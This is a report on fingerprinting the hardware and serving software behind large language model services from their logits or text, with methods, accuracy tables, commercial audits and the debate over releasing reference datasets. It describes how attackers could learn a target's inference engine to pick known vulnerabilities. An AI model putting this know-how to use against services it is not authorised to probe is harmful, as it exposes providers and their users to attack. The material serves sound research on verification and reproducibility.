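# Releasing logit datasets for platform identification: reproducibility and the risk of misuse

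## Logits, platforms and the data in question

A large language model produces text by computing long lists of numbers, one list for each piece of text it adds. The numbers depend very slightly on the hardware and software that compute them. Given enough of a model's output, researchers can often use these differences to tell which type of graphics processor (GPU) and which serving program produced it. This is called platform identification, or fingerprinting. Customers can use it to check that a company runs a model on the expensive hardware it advertises, but attackers can also use it to learn what server software a target runs, and therefore which known security holes to try.

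Both need something to compare against. Someone has to run a model on machines of known type, then record and label the outputs, before a classifier (a program that learns to sort examples into categories) can learn the differences. At least two research groups have built such collections. Publishing them, along with the code, would help others reproduce the research but could also help attackers. Whether the groups should publish depends a good deal on what a collection contains.

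### From text to a token

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often more than a hundred thousand entries long. Given the tokens so far, the model computes one raw score for every entry in the vocabulary. That score is the logit. A standard formula then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

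Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and starts again.

In a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities at temperature 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5 the first token's share rises to 0.87, so a lower temperature makes the output more predictable. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software always takes the token with the highest logit.

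Services that expose any of these numbers usually expose log-probabilities (logprobs), the logarithms of the $p_i$. In the toy case, the first token's logprob at temperature 1 is −0.41. At that temperature, each logprob is its logit minus a constant that is the same for every token, so the gap between two logprobs equals the gap between the two logits. Converting logits to logprobs therefore preserves any trace the platform left in those gaps. However, common deployments give users only the text, as Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) note in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*.

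The same prompt often gives different answers even at temperature 0, which removes random sampling. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes this variation both in commercial services and in models that people run on their own machines with open-source software.

### Why the platform leaves a trace

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits, and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the sum 100.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 on an imaginary machine that rounds each result to a whole number. Adding from the left, the machine gets 100.8, which rounds to 101, then 101.5, which rounds to 102. Adding the two small numbers first, it gets 0.9, which rounds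 to 1, then 101.4, which rounds to 101. The true sum is 101.3. Both orders follow the machine's rules for arithmetic, but their results differ by 1.

The same thing happens on real GPUs, but in much later decimal places. Wimbauer and colleagues took two 100-by-100 matrices, one filled with 0.02 and the other with 0.005, and computed a quantity equivalent to the sum of 10,000 products of 0.0001 each. The exact answer is 1. An Nvidia A100 returned 0.99999994 and an Nvidia H100 returned 0.99999905. The H100's error is sixteen times the A100's, but both are far too small to notice in ordinary use.

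The GPUs produce different results because a matrix multiplication consists of many sums, and a GPU splits each sum among many workers and then combines the partial results. The split depends on the kernel, the small routine that carries out the operation. As *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains, Nvidia's libraries choose among many kernels using rules of thumb that depend on the GPU's architecture and the shape of the matrices. The hardware also affects the results. Tensor cores, the units on Nvidia GPUs that multiply matrices, cut off low-order digits inside a sum, and the width of their intermediate results changes between GPU generations. Reordering the sums in software therefore cannot remove this part of the trace. Even a program that nominally uses 32-bit numbers may get less precision than its author expects, because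 tensor cores typically run such programs in a format that rounds the inputs to a 10-bit significand unless the programmer turns it off.

Software also affects the logits. The number format matters because the 16-bit formats FP16 and BF16 round more coarsely than 32-bit formats do, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains. The attention backend, the routine that relates each token to the earlier ones, matters too. The inference engine sits above both and is the program that loads the model's parameters, runs the computation and serves the results. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), a study of these engines by Pape and colleagues, gives Llama-3 as an example of a model and vLLM as an example of an engine. GPU type, number format, attention backend and engine together make up the platform.

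A single platform can also produce different logits for the same input. Engines group requests from different users into batches to save time, and *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the batch size changes the order of additions for every request in the batch. In a passage singled out by the software developer Simon Willison, the Thinking Machines essay attributes most of the variation in commercial services to changing load, which changes the batch size. It rejects the popular explanation that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order. Anyone collecting data for platform identification also has to record the batch size, because Zhang and colleagues found that they could tell hardware apart only when the batch size matched.

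These small numerical differences usually don't change the text, because the highest logit stays highest. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that when two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a tiny perturbation can swap them, and the whole continuation can then diverge because each new token depends on the ones before it. Wimbauer and colleagues give an example in which they asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at temperature 0 on three platforms, whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup.

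| Engine | Attention backend | GPU | Probability of "Yes" | Probability of "No" | Logit gap, Yes minus No |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang | FlashAttention | A100 | 0.3775 | 0.6224 | −0.50 |
| SGLang | FlashInfer | H100 | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0.00 |
| TensorRT-LLM | FlashInfer | H100 | 0.5622 | 0.4378 | +0.25 |

The last column follows from the other two because the gap between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The gaps are almost exact multiples of 0.25, probably because of the number format. The model ran in BF16, which keeps eight significant binary digits, so a logit between 16 and 32 can only change in steps of 0.125, and a larger one in larger steps. A tiny discrepancy can therefore push a logit to the next step, making the difference easy to see. The example is limited as evidence because the question comes from a set that the researchers designed to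 bring out such differences. The GPU and the attention backend also both change between the first and second rows, so the shift can't be attributed to the GPU alone. Only the engine changes between the second and third rows.

### What a tester can and cannot tell apart

Some platforms cannot be distinguished by their logits. Zhang and colleagues compared two older Nvidia cards, the Quadro RTX 8000 and the GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, and found no numerical difference in any logit they tested. Changing only the version of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, also made no measurable difference for the image-recognition model they tried. Platforms that give bit-identical results form an equivalence class. A classifier can at best identify the class, and more data of the same kind will not help it distinguish the platforms within it.

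How much the tester knows about the model matters more. In the white-box case, the tester knows which model the service runs and can run a copy, while in the black-box case the tester can see only the outputs. The lay summary of *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* gives Llama, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download, as an example of the first and ChatGPT, a closed model, as an example of the second. For black-box targets, the researchers had to train on other models and rely on the patterns carrying over, which worked much less well. A set of labelled logits from one open-weight model is therefore useful mainly for testing services that run that same model.

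Papers use "black-box" and "white-box" differently. Wimbauer and colleagues call their method black-box because it uses only text responses. But their tester knows the model and can run it on reference machines, so the setting is white-box by the definition Zhang's group uses, though the tester sees less of the output. Wimbauer and colleagues also say that collecting such references is infeasible for proprietary systems from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

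### The promised dataset

Zhang and colleagues wrote for companies that pay for access to a model on someone else's hardware, a common arrangement in which buyers have no way to verify what they get. They mention reports that some providers may deliver slightly different models from the ones they advertise, often to save on hardware. Their paper appeared as a preprint in 2024 and at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. They wrote in it that they would open-source their logit dataset and code on acceptance.

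The preprint's abstract links to a GitHub code repository under the account of the first author, Cheng Zhang, but the abstract in the conference proceedings has no link. Neither abstract mentions a dataset, and Zhang's personal web page lists the paper without mentioning one. These sources therefore don't confirm that the labelled logits have been released. The repository may contain the full data, a sample, or only the scripts that generate it.

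None of this is evidence that the group decided to withhold anything on security grounds. There are duller explanations, size among them. A full list of 32-bit logits for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens takes up 0.6 megabytes, and that is for a single generated token. Saving all of them for 256 responses of 100 tokens on each of 18 platforms would take roughly 280 gigabytes. (The researchers kept only a sample of tokens and logits, which brings the figure down a long way.)

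The later paper by Wimbauer and colleagues links no code or data of its own, but it lists engine versions, GPU types and exact model revisions. It also describes the prompts in enough detail that a determined reader could rebuild much of the experiment. Wimbauer and colleagues write that misuse "cannot be entirely prevented" and offer defences for providers. They do not discuss whether anyone should publish reference data.

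"The dataset" is in any case too coarse a term for what a group could release. A release can include any of the following parts without the others:

- The prompts. Zhang's group sent language models requests padded with random words, to make them produce random words in return. Wimbauer's group used 6,950 prompts, of which 5,000 were yes/no questions from a public benchmark.
- The collection code, which sets up a model on a given platform, sends the prompts and stores what comes back.
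- The labelled logits, which are the reference data proper. In Zhang's largest language-model experiment the labels covered 18 combinations of three GPU types, two number formats and three attention kernels. Wimbauer's equivalent is a set of labelled text responses from 30 systems.
- The trained classifier. It is usually much smaller than the data, and it is ready to use.
- Logits taken from commercial services. These come without reliable labels, since outsiders don't know the provider's platform, and they concern a company that may not have agreed to the collection. The language-model experiments in Zhang's paper ran open-weight models on GPUs of known type, so the promised dataset need not contain anything of this sort.

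Some of the parts can be produced from others. Anyone with the prompts, the code and access to the right GPUs can regenerate labelled logits, and anyone with labelled logits can train a classifier on modest hardware, but nobody can recover the logits from the classifier. Logits without their prompts are of little use for testing a live service, because the tester has to send the same inputs to get comparable numbers.

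### Checking old data and collecting new

Reproducibility here covers two activities that need different parts of the release. The first, rerunning the analysis, means training the classifier again on the published logits and checking whether it reaches the reported accuracy. This requires no special GPUs and can catch errors in training or scoring. It also lets a reader investigate questions that the original researchers did not. For example, in their experiments on image models, Zhang and colleagues reported training accuracy, which is the classifier's accuracy on the examples it learned from, because they reasoned that a tester would send exactly the same images again. A reader with the logits could hold some of them out of training and measure the accuracy on those.

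Repeating the experiment means obtaining the GPUs, installing the engines and collecting new logits. This tests the finding itself, but it is difficult because the platform effects under study also prevent exact repetition. Suppose a second group collects new logits and its classifier fails. The first result may have been wrong, or the second group may have used a newer engine version or a batch size that caused the library to use a different kernel. If the second group had the original logits, rather than only the paper's description of the platform, it could at least check whether its own logits differed.

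Papers often describe their inference setup poorly. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a book on running and evaluating language models, cites a survey by Pape and colleagues, who screened about 35,000 machine-learning papers and found 9,018 that ran language models locally. Among those that released no code, only about 36 percent named the inference engine. A third of the released code repositories specified no software dependencies.

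The omission can change results. Pape's group held the model, prompts, precision and hardware fixed and changed only the engine, and one model's accuracy on a standard set of school mathematics problems varied by 16.6 percentage points across five engines. Some of that variation came from default settings that a user could correct, not from rounding. But in the book's own experiments, changing only the attention backend within a single engine altered the generated text on 39 to 55 percent of prompts. Repeating a platform-identification study from the paper alone requires a more exact account of the platform than most papers in the field supply.

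No one has held a formal debate about publishing this kind of dataset, so this report draws the positions from the fingerprinting papers, conference rules, decisions by model providers, and the much older argument over publishing security research. One position is to publish the data and code in full, so that other researchers can check the results and customers can test the services they pay for. Another is to publish the method but withhold the data and code, on the grounds that they save an attacker the work of building a reference collection. The middle position is conditional release, in which researchers publish some parts openly and delay or restrict the rest, for example until the affected providers have had time to respond.

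## How a platform is identified from a model's outputs

In the main methods of platform identification, a tester runs a known model on several known platforms, finds inputs for which the outputs differ, then sends those inputs to a service and compares its outputs with those from the known platforms. The methods differ mostly in how much of the output they need. The earliest experiments used the full scores of image classifiers, a later method uses a language model's logprobs, and the newest uses generated text.

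### Pictures on a decision boundary

The work began at the University of Innsbruck with CPUs and image classifiers, which give a picture a confidence score for each of a fixed set of labels. In *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines*, Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021) ran three such models on nine machines, three of their own and six rented from Google and Amazon. They grouped the machines into equivalence classes, placing machines together if they produced identical scores for the same picture. The simplest model split the nine machines into four classes, and each of the two larger models split them into six. Two Skylake machines, one from Google and one from Amazon, always fell into the same class. When the researchers removed the simplest model's convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, all nine machines produced the same scores, so machines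 diverge only when a model does enough arithmetic of the right kind.

Many services return only the final label, which hides nearly all of this because the highest score almost always stays highest. The Innsbruck group therefore built pictures whose labels do change, and called them boundary samples. They started from an ordinary picture and repeatedly adjusted its pixels by

$$x_i = x_{i-1} + l\,\alpha\,\delta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x m(x_{i-1})\big)$$

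Here $x$ is the picture, $\alpha$ is a fixed step size, and the gradient $\nabla_x m$ gives the direction in which changing the pixels alters the model's output fastest. The factor $\delta$ is the gap between the two highest confidence scores, so the steps shrink as the picture approaches the point where two labels tie. The factor $l$ is 1 or −1 and changes sign when the picture overshoots that point. The search stops when the gap falls below $10^{-8}$. At that distance, rounding differences between processors can put the same picture on opposite sides of the boundary. In batches of 100 attempts, the labels differed between machines for 48, 12 and 3 percent of the pictures, depending on the model.

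The low rates came partly from searching without reference to the other machines. In *iNNformant*, Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021) approached the boundary on a local computer, then used scores and gradients from the remote machines for the last steps, until one of four processor families gave a different label from the other three. Starting from 400 pictures for each model, they succeeded with 70.5 percent for a model that classifies clothing and 28.25 percent for one that classifies small photographs of animals and vehicles. In one example, an altered picture of a shirt was labelled "Shirt" on an AMD Rome processor, with a confidence of 50.00011 percent, and "Coat" on Intel's Sandy Bridge and Ivy Bridge processors, with 49.99996 percent.

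If an attempt fails, the tester can try another starting picture, which may work. Schlögl and colleagues calculated that 40 attempts on the clothing model, or 85 on the photograph model, would give a better than 99 percent chance of singling out even the hardest family. The main restriction is that the search needs gradients, so the tester must have the model's parameters and be able to run the model on every candidate machine.

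*Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) extends the group's earlier comparison to 75 platforms and reports up to 26 different outputs for a single input. The 64 CPU platforms fell into between 3 and 16 classes, depending on the model. The classes followed the processors' vector instructions, which handle several numbers at once and so fix the order of additions. They also depended on the number of cores. On one set of processors, the number of classes fell from five to three as the core count rose from 2 to 16, because each core's share of the work became too small for the widest instructions.

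All 11 GPU platforms differed from one another, which helps a tester tell them apart, but 39 of the 99 GPU outputs also changed from run to run. The software timed several convolution algorithms just before the first input and kept the fastest, so a chance delay could change which algorithm it used and therefore the arithmetic. One Nvidia P100 produced four different results in 33 runs. A single reference output per GPU would therefore have been unreliable for identifying the platform.

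### Border inputs on GPUs

Zhang and colleagues renamed boundary samples border inputs and changed the way of finding them. Suppose the same model runs on two platforms, A and B. For a picture $x$, platform A returns the scores $s_A$ and the label $y_A$, while platform B returns $s_B$ and $y_B$. The researchers adjust the picture to make the following loss as large as possible:

$$J(x) = C(s_A,\,y_B) + C(s_B,\,y_A)$$

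Here $C$ is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly a set of scores fits a label. The loss is the misfit between A's scores and B's label plus the misfit between B's scores and A's label. While the platforms agree on a label, raising the loss pushes the picture away from that label and towards the boundary. If the picture crosses the boundary on both platforms at once, the shared label changes and the next step pushes the picture back. If it crosses on only one, the search has succeeded, and further steps widen the disagreement. At the end, the researchers round each pixel to a whole number from 0 to 255 so that they can send the result as an ordinary image file.

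A tester with $N$ candidate platforms can repeat this for every pair, which takes $N(N-1)/2$ searches, or 153 for 18 platforms. Zhang and colleagues also give a version of the loss that separates one platform from all the others at once, for use when there are few candidates.

On image models, the method distinguished every number format tested on a single GPU. It also distinguished the Quadro RTX 8000 from the much newer A100 in most formats. *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends* (Möller, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) applied a related idea to the underlying mathematical libraries, amplifying the small differences between, for example, Intel's MKL and Nvidia's CUDA.

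The method did not work reliably on language models, mainly because a token, unlike a pixel, cannot be changed slightly, only replaced with another token. The software represents each token as a long row of zeros with a single 1. A gradient step turns this into a row of assorted numbers, and the software then picks the largest entry to get back to a real token. Many steps therefore change nothing, and others replace a token with an unrelated one. With enough restarts, Zhang and colleagues found some requests that produced different responses under different number formats, but they judged the search too unstable to use. The search also takes a lot of GPU memory, because computing a gradient means storing the intermediate results of the whole model.

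Border inputs for language models turn out to be common, and the earlier failure was in the search. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found them by trial and error, without gradients. They sent one-token prompts at temperature 0, three times each, and kept any prompt that produced more than one first token. Of 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, 78 percent had at least one such prompt. Exact ties between logits would almost never happen if computers stored real numbers exactly, and the researchers attribute them to coarse rounding and variation between runs.

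According to the researchers' theory, ties are so useful because they make small changes in the logits easy to detect at low temperatures. As the temperature approaches zero, a model with one clearly most likely token always returns that token, and a small change in the logits does not affect the output. If two tokens are tied for most likely, each appears about half the time, and even a tiny change makes the model return one of them every time. In the researchers' analysis, the signal-to-noise ratio for detecting a small change falls to zero when one token is clearly most likely and grows without limit when two are tied.

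Chauvin and colleagues used this to monitor 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes, one of which matched a provider's public notice that it had replaced the model. Their method does not identify platforms, because a new GPU, number format or model could trigger the same alarm. A tester would need labelled reference data to tell which one had caused it.

### Reading the logits

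For language models, Zhang and colleagues use a method that needs no search. They ask the model for 16 random words and supply the first three words of its answer. They use random words because many continuations are about equally plausible, which keeps the highest logits close together. For each token the model generates, they record the 256 highest logits, or the logprobs if a service returns those.

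They then split every number into its parts. A 32-bit floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a 23-bit fraction. The first logprob in the three-token example from the previous section is roughly −0.4076, or −1.6304 × 2⁻². The computer stores this as a sign of 1, an exponent of 125 (−2 plus a fixed offset of 127) and a fraction of about 5,288,000 out of a possible 8,388,608. If rounding on another platform changes the last binary digit, the logprob changes by 0.00000003, which is hard to detect among numbers that differ by whole units, but the fraction changes by exactly 1. Splitting the number therefore gives the classifier direct access to the digits where the rounding differences lie.

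The researchers join the integers from four responses into one training example. They use these examples to train a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary leaving the widest gap between groups. The method requires 256 requests per platform.

| What the classifier had to tell apart | Classes | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPU types, two number formats, three attention kernels | 18 | 83.9% | 5.6% |
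| SGLang on two GPU types, with two number formats, two attention backends and two ways of dividing the work among GPUs | 16 | 99.1% | 6.3% |
| A 70-billion-parameter Llama on one AMD and three Nvidia GPU types, two number formats | 8 | 97.3% | 12.5% |
| Chips from Amazon, AMD and Nvidia, two number formats | 6 | 96.4% | 16.7% |
| Four number formats, model known (three models) | 4 | 99.5–100% | 25% |
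| Four number formats, model not in the training data | 4 | 22.7–60.3% | 25% |

The 83.9 percent in the first row averages two very different results. The classifier identified all nine BF16 platforms perfectly. The nine FP16 platforms scored between 64 and 74 percent, so it got about one FP16 example in three wrong. A likely reason is that BF16 keeps three fewer significant binary digits than FP16, which makes its rounding errors larger and easier to detect.

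Accuracy also depends on how many platforms the classifier has to choose from, so an accuracy figure means little without the list of candidates. The classifier was always right when choosing between an A100 and an A6000, both in FP16, and when choosing between two attention kernels on one A100. The errors appeared when it had to choose among all the combinations at once.

The SGLang test was closer to commercial conditions, since the researchers rented cloud GPUs and collected the responses through the same kind of interface that customers use. The near-perfect result shows that the traces survive SGLang's caching and scheduling, but not that a production engine makes identification easier, because the GPUs and attention routines differed from those in the 18-class test. When the researchers merged the 16 labels into two, one for each GPU type, accuracy was 98.5 percent. Those two labels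 are enough for a customer who only wants to know which GPU is in use.

The weakest evidence is in the last row of the table, where Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on some of eight language models and tested it on the rest, as a tester would have to do with a closed model. The lowest score, below chance, was for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. The classifier got most of the 8-bit examples right but none of the FP16 or BF16 ones, which suggests that it was labelling nearly everything as 8-bit. The scores between 54 and 60 percent were all for Qwen models, and in each of those tests the training data included at least one other Qwen model. The traces may carry over only within a family of models, though four tests are too few to be sure. The tests also covered only number formats, so they give no evidence that anyone can identify the GPU behind a language model they cannot run.

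### Working from text alone

Ordinary text carries little information about the platform. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) reran a provider's requests on a trusted copy of the model with the same random seed, which fixes the random choices in sampling, and more than 98 percent of the tokens matched. A method that uses only text has to concentrate on the rare places where tokens differ. Wimbauer and colleagues did so with four sets of prompts, each of which stresses a different stage of the computation.

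| Prompt set | Number | Task for the model | Stage | Value recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 1,700 | Return an odd string of characters placed in unrelated text | Generating tokens one by one | 1 if the string is there, otherwise 0 |
| Yes/no | 5,000 | Answer a factual question in one word | Processing the prompt | 1 for "yes", otherwise 0 |
| Long context | 150 | Find a number in a long run of random words | Processing a long prompt in pieces | 1 if the number is right, otherwise 0 |
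| Repetition | 100 | Repeat a word or sentence 100 times | Reusing stored results | The number of repetitions, as a share of 100 |

The researchers represented each system as a row of 6,950 values between 0 and 1, derived from its answers. They trained three random forests on these rows, one each for the engine, the attention backend and the GPU. A random forest combines the answers of many decision trees, each grown from a random part of the data. The reference data came from 30 systems, which covered ten workable pairings of engine and backend, each on an H100, an A100 and an L4. They repeated the experiment with three open-weight models of roughly three to seven billion parameters.

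The question about England and the 1966 World Cup, from the previous section, shows how the values separate systems. At temperature 0, the two SGLang systems answer "No" and TensorRT-LLM answers "Yes", so this question contributes the values 0, 0 and 1. These values distinguish TensorRT-LLM from the SGLang systems. The two SGLang systems have different logits but give the same answer, so the tester needs a different question to tell them apart. In principle, five yes/no answers give 32 combinations, enough for 30 systems, but only if every question splits the systems evenly. Real questions split them far less evenly. About ten prompts were enough to identify the engine, and close to a hundred were enough to identify the backend or the GPU.

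With all the prompts and temperature 0, the classifiers correctly identified every component of every system for all three models. Wimbauer and colleagues then found that as few as 113 prompts could give the same result. The most useful prompts varied with the model. For Llama-3.2, they were almost all yes/no questions, while Qwen3-4B, which writes out its reasoning before answering, required more of the long-context prompts.

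The perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears because, as the researchers explain, removing randomness turns the task into looking up a known pattern. The same 30 systems supplied the training and test data, and every prompt had the same position in its batch, so each system's answers matched its own earlier answers. The experiment is the first to show that each of the 30 systems leaves a distinguishable pattern in text, but it provides less evidence about systems that differ from all 30.

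### Temperature

Many chat services run at a temperature above zero, so the same question can get different answers from the same system. The tester then has to ask repeatedly and compare frequencies. Applying the probability formula from the previous section to the logit gaps for the World Cup question gives the number of "Yes" answers to expect from 50 attempts:

| System | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.9 |
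|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang, FlashAttention, A100 | 0 | 8 | 18 |
| SGLang, FlashInfer, H100 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| TensorRT-LLM, FlashInfer, H100 | 50 | 35 | 28 |

Chance alone moves such counts by three or four in either direction. At temperature 0.3, the three systems are still easy to distinguish, and a little randomness helps by separating the two SGLang systems that gave identical answers at temperature 0. At 0.9, the counts of 25 and 28 are too close to distinguish those two systems using one question.

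Over all the prompts, randomness lowered accuracy much more than it raised it. Wimbauer and colleagues trained on 768 responses per prompt and tested on 50. The table below shows how their accuracy fell, averaged over the three models. The last column gives the range when they trained at one non-zero temperature and tested at another.

| Component | Chance | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.6 | T = 0.9 | Different temperatures |
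|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 25% | 100% | 80% | 76% | 76% | 38–49% |
| Attention backend | 17% | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% | 30–38% |
| GPU type | 33% | 100% | 78% | 59% | 58% | 34–42% |

Accuracy stays highest for the engine, which is also the component that matters most to an attacker looking for known security holes. For GPU type, which a paying customer would most like to check, accuracy falls to an average of 58 percent, against 33 percent for guessing. The results again varied widely across models and temperatures. The classifier identified the GPU behind Qwen2.5-7B 98 percent of the time at temperature 0.3, but the GPU behind Llama-3.2 only 47 percent of the time at 0.9. Repeating each question improved accuracy, but the gains levelled off after 10 to 20 repetitions.

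The drop in the last column is even larger, and accuracy for GPU type falls almost to chance. The table of expected answers shows why. Suppose the service runs on the A100 at temperature 0.9 and returns 18 "Yes" answers, but the tester collected reference data at 0.3, where the three systems gave 8, 25 and 35. The nearest match is 25, which is the wrong system. The reference data must therefore match the service's temperature as well as its model. Testers can often match the temperature, because many services leave it at its default or let the customer set it. Wimbauer and colleagues also suggest estimating it from how much repeated answers vary.

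### Commercial services

In all the platform-identification experiments above, the researchers set up the systems themselves and so knew the right answers. Researchers studying commercial endpoints cannot check their results this way, and they have mostly tried to make coarser distinctions.

Number format is the easiest to detect. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints serving the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B, scoring how closely each one's outputs matched a BF16 reference. The 13 BF16 endpoints averaged 99.7, while the six that their providers labelled "Turbo" or FP8 (an 8-bit format) averaged 92.1. The gap is wide because lower precision changes every number in the model by far more than a different order of addition does. Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit storage almost without error from only 300 tokens of text. For one Qwen model, however, harmless differences between A100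 and H200 GPUs made it harder for them to notice that a provider had raised the temperature by 0.1.

Providers serving the same model also differ in their outputs. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) found that at temperature 0, 90.4 percent of its experimental settings gave the same answer every time within a single provider, compared with 84.5 percent when providers of the same model were pooled. Some deployments of the same model evidently give stable but different answers. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses such differences to identify providers. Its method compares an unknown endpoint with fingerprints of known providers serving the same model and picks the closest, which was the right provider in each case the paper shows.

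This identifies a company, which is still far from identifying a GPU or an engine, because providers may use different system prompts, chat templates or default settings, any of which would change the text. Anyone can buy reference responses from a named provider, but labels for the hardware behind them are much harder to get. Without those labels, nobody can check whether a method that works on 30 laboratory systems also works on a commercial one.

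### Where identification fails

Some platforms produce identical outputs, so the outputs cannot be used to tell them apart. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) ran image classifiers on four Raspberry Pi computers with three generations of ARM processor. In 32-bit floating point, with the same software routine, all four computers gave byte-identical outputs. Switching to a different routine on one of them changed the scores for all 1,000 test pictures but none of the labels. When the researchers converted the model to 8-bit integers, every combination of computer and routine gave identical outputs. Two larger image models in 8-bit form also gave identical results on two of the computers, although timings confirmed that the processors were using different instructions.

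Integers behave this way because adding them involves no rounding, so the order of the additions doesn't matter. However, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra trace differences between some Intel and AMD processors to a 16-bit cap on intermediate results. The finding is also hard to extend to large language models on GPUs, since their 8-bit versions usually do some of the arithmetic in floating point. Still, it shows that an equivalence class can include quite different hardware, and that a provider's choice of number format can determine whether outputs differ between platforms at all.

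Batch size limits identification less than it first appeared to. Zhang and colleagues needed reference data with the same batch size as the outputs being tested, so they concluded that a tester would have to collect data for each common size. Wimbauer and colleagues trained on batches of 32, 64 and 128 together and tested on batches of 256. At temperature 0, accuracy was 90 to 99 percent for the engine, 77 to 97 percent for the attention backend and 68 to 97 percent for the GPU. Training on several sizes evidently lets the classifier use features that don't depend on any one of them. But the test batches were all the same size, while batch sizes on a busy service vary. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) raises the possibility that an attacker could use the resulting variation in outputs to learn a provider's batch size or load. The same variation adds noise for someone trying to identify the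 GPU, on top of any noise the provider adds on purpose.

The hardest limit is missing reference data. A classifier can return only the labels it was trained on, so it will label an unfamiliar chip as one from its training data. Wimbauer and colleagues tested part of this problem by, for example, leaving every A100 system out of training and then testing only on A100 systems. The engine remained the easiest component to identify. That helps when one part of a system is unknown, but a tester has no reference data for a company that writes its own engine for its own chips.

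Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic about hardware, because testers can rent every known platform suitable for serving models. *Hawkeye* (2026) deals with reproducing a GPU's arithmetic on an ordinary CPU, including a calculation that gives 0 on an Nvidia L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. If that became practical for whole language models, a tester could generate reference logits for a GPU without renting or owning one. This would not help with closed models, because the tester would still lack their parameters.

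## The case for publishing the data and code in full

The case for full release starts with customers, who pay for a particular model on particular hardware but see only the output. Zhang and colleagues worry about providers that cut costs with cheaper GPUs or altered models, and about a middleman who resells an honest provider's service and cheats both sides. The hardware can matter even when the answers look right, because a provider might use GPUs without a trusted execution environment (a protected mode that stops the machine's operator from reading a customer's data) or keep them in a country the contract prohibits.

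The paper proposes a bill of materials, a list of the hardware and software behind a service, which customers could check against the service's outputs. In its impact statement, where machine-learning researchers discuss the consequences of their work, such checks are expected to encourage common standards for documenting systems and help engineers trace odd behaviour to the component that causes it. The statement discusses benefits but not misuse. Yet an appendix suggests adding noise to a service's outputs to make identification harder, and calls the people doing the identifying "attackers".

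Logits can help establish the GPU type but not its location, because an H100 in one country should compute the same logits as an H100 in another if the software and batch size match. The GPU type can show that a chip is too old to have a protected mode, but not that a provider has switched the mode on.

### Audits of commercial services

Zhang and colleagues base their worry about altered models on one provider's public discussion of how to cut costs. Audits of real services give better evidence. For *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin collected answers from 31 endpoints that nine companies ran in the summer of 2024. Each endpoint offered one of four open-weight Llama models from Meta, so the researchers could generate reference answers themselves.

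The answers were random samples, so a single mismatch would prove nothing. The researchers instead compared whole collections of answers, using a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(p,p')] + \mathbb{E}[k(q,q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p,q)]$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are two reference answers to a prompt, $q$ and $q'$ are two answers from the service, and $k$ counts the positions at which two answers have the same character. Suppose every answer is either "Y" or "N", and the reference model answers "Y" 50 percent of the time while the service answers "Y" 80 percent of the time. Two reference answers then agree with probability 0.5, two service answers agree with probability 0.68, and a reference answer and a service answer agree with probability 0.5. The distance is 0.5 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.18. It would be zero if the service also answered "Y" 50 percent of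 the time.

Two batches from the same model will be some distance apart by chance, so the researchers worked out how large that distance tends to be. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed significantly from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's model. Each audit used an average of ten answers per prompt for 20 or 25 prompts and cost less than a dollar.

The test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and all of Azure's, Deepinfra's and Together's passed. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's version about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimization that would change the answers. However, the test cannot establish why an endpoint differs, and it has little power to distinguish 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic. It would probably miss a change of GPU that kept the same number format.

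Gao and colleagues released their code and about 1.1 million completions from five models in several number formats and from the commercial endpoints. Competitors who doubt the result can therefore rerun the analysis. This matters because Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together, one of the companies that passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

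Later researchers have reused the test more visibly than the completions. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) ran it on fresh samples to compare it with their own cheaper method, which monitors a service for changes over time. They send the letter "x", ask for one token in return, and record the logprobs of the most likely tokens. These logprobs vary between identical requests, so the researchers average them and measure how far the averages have moved.

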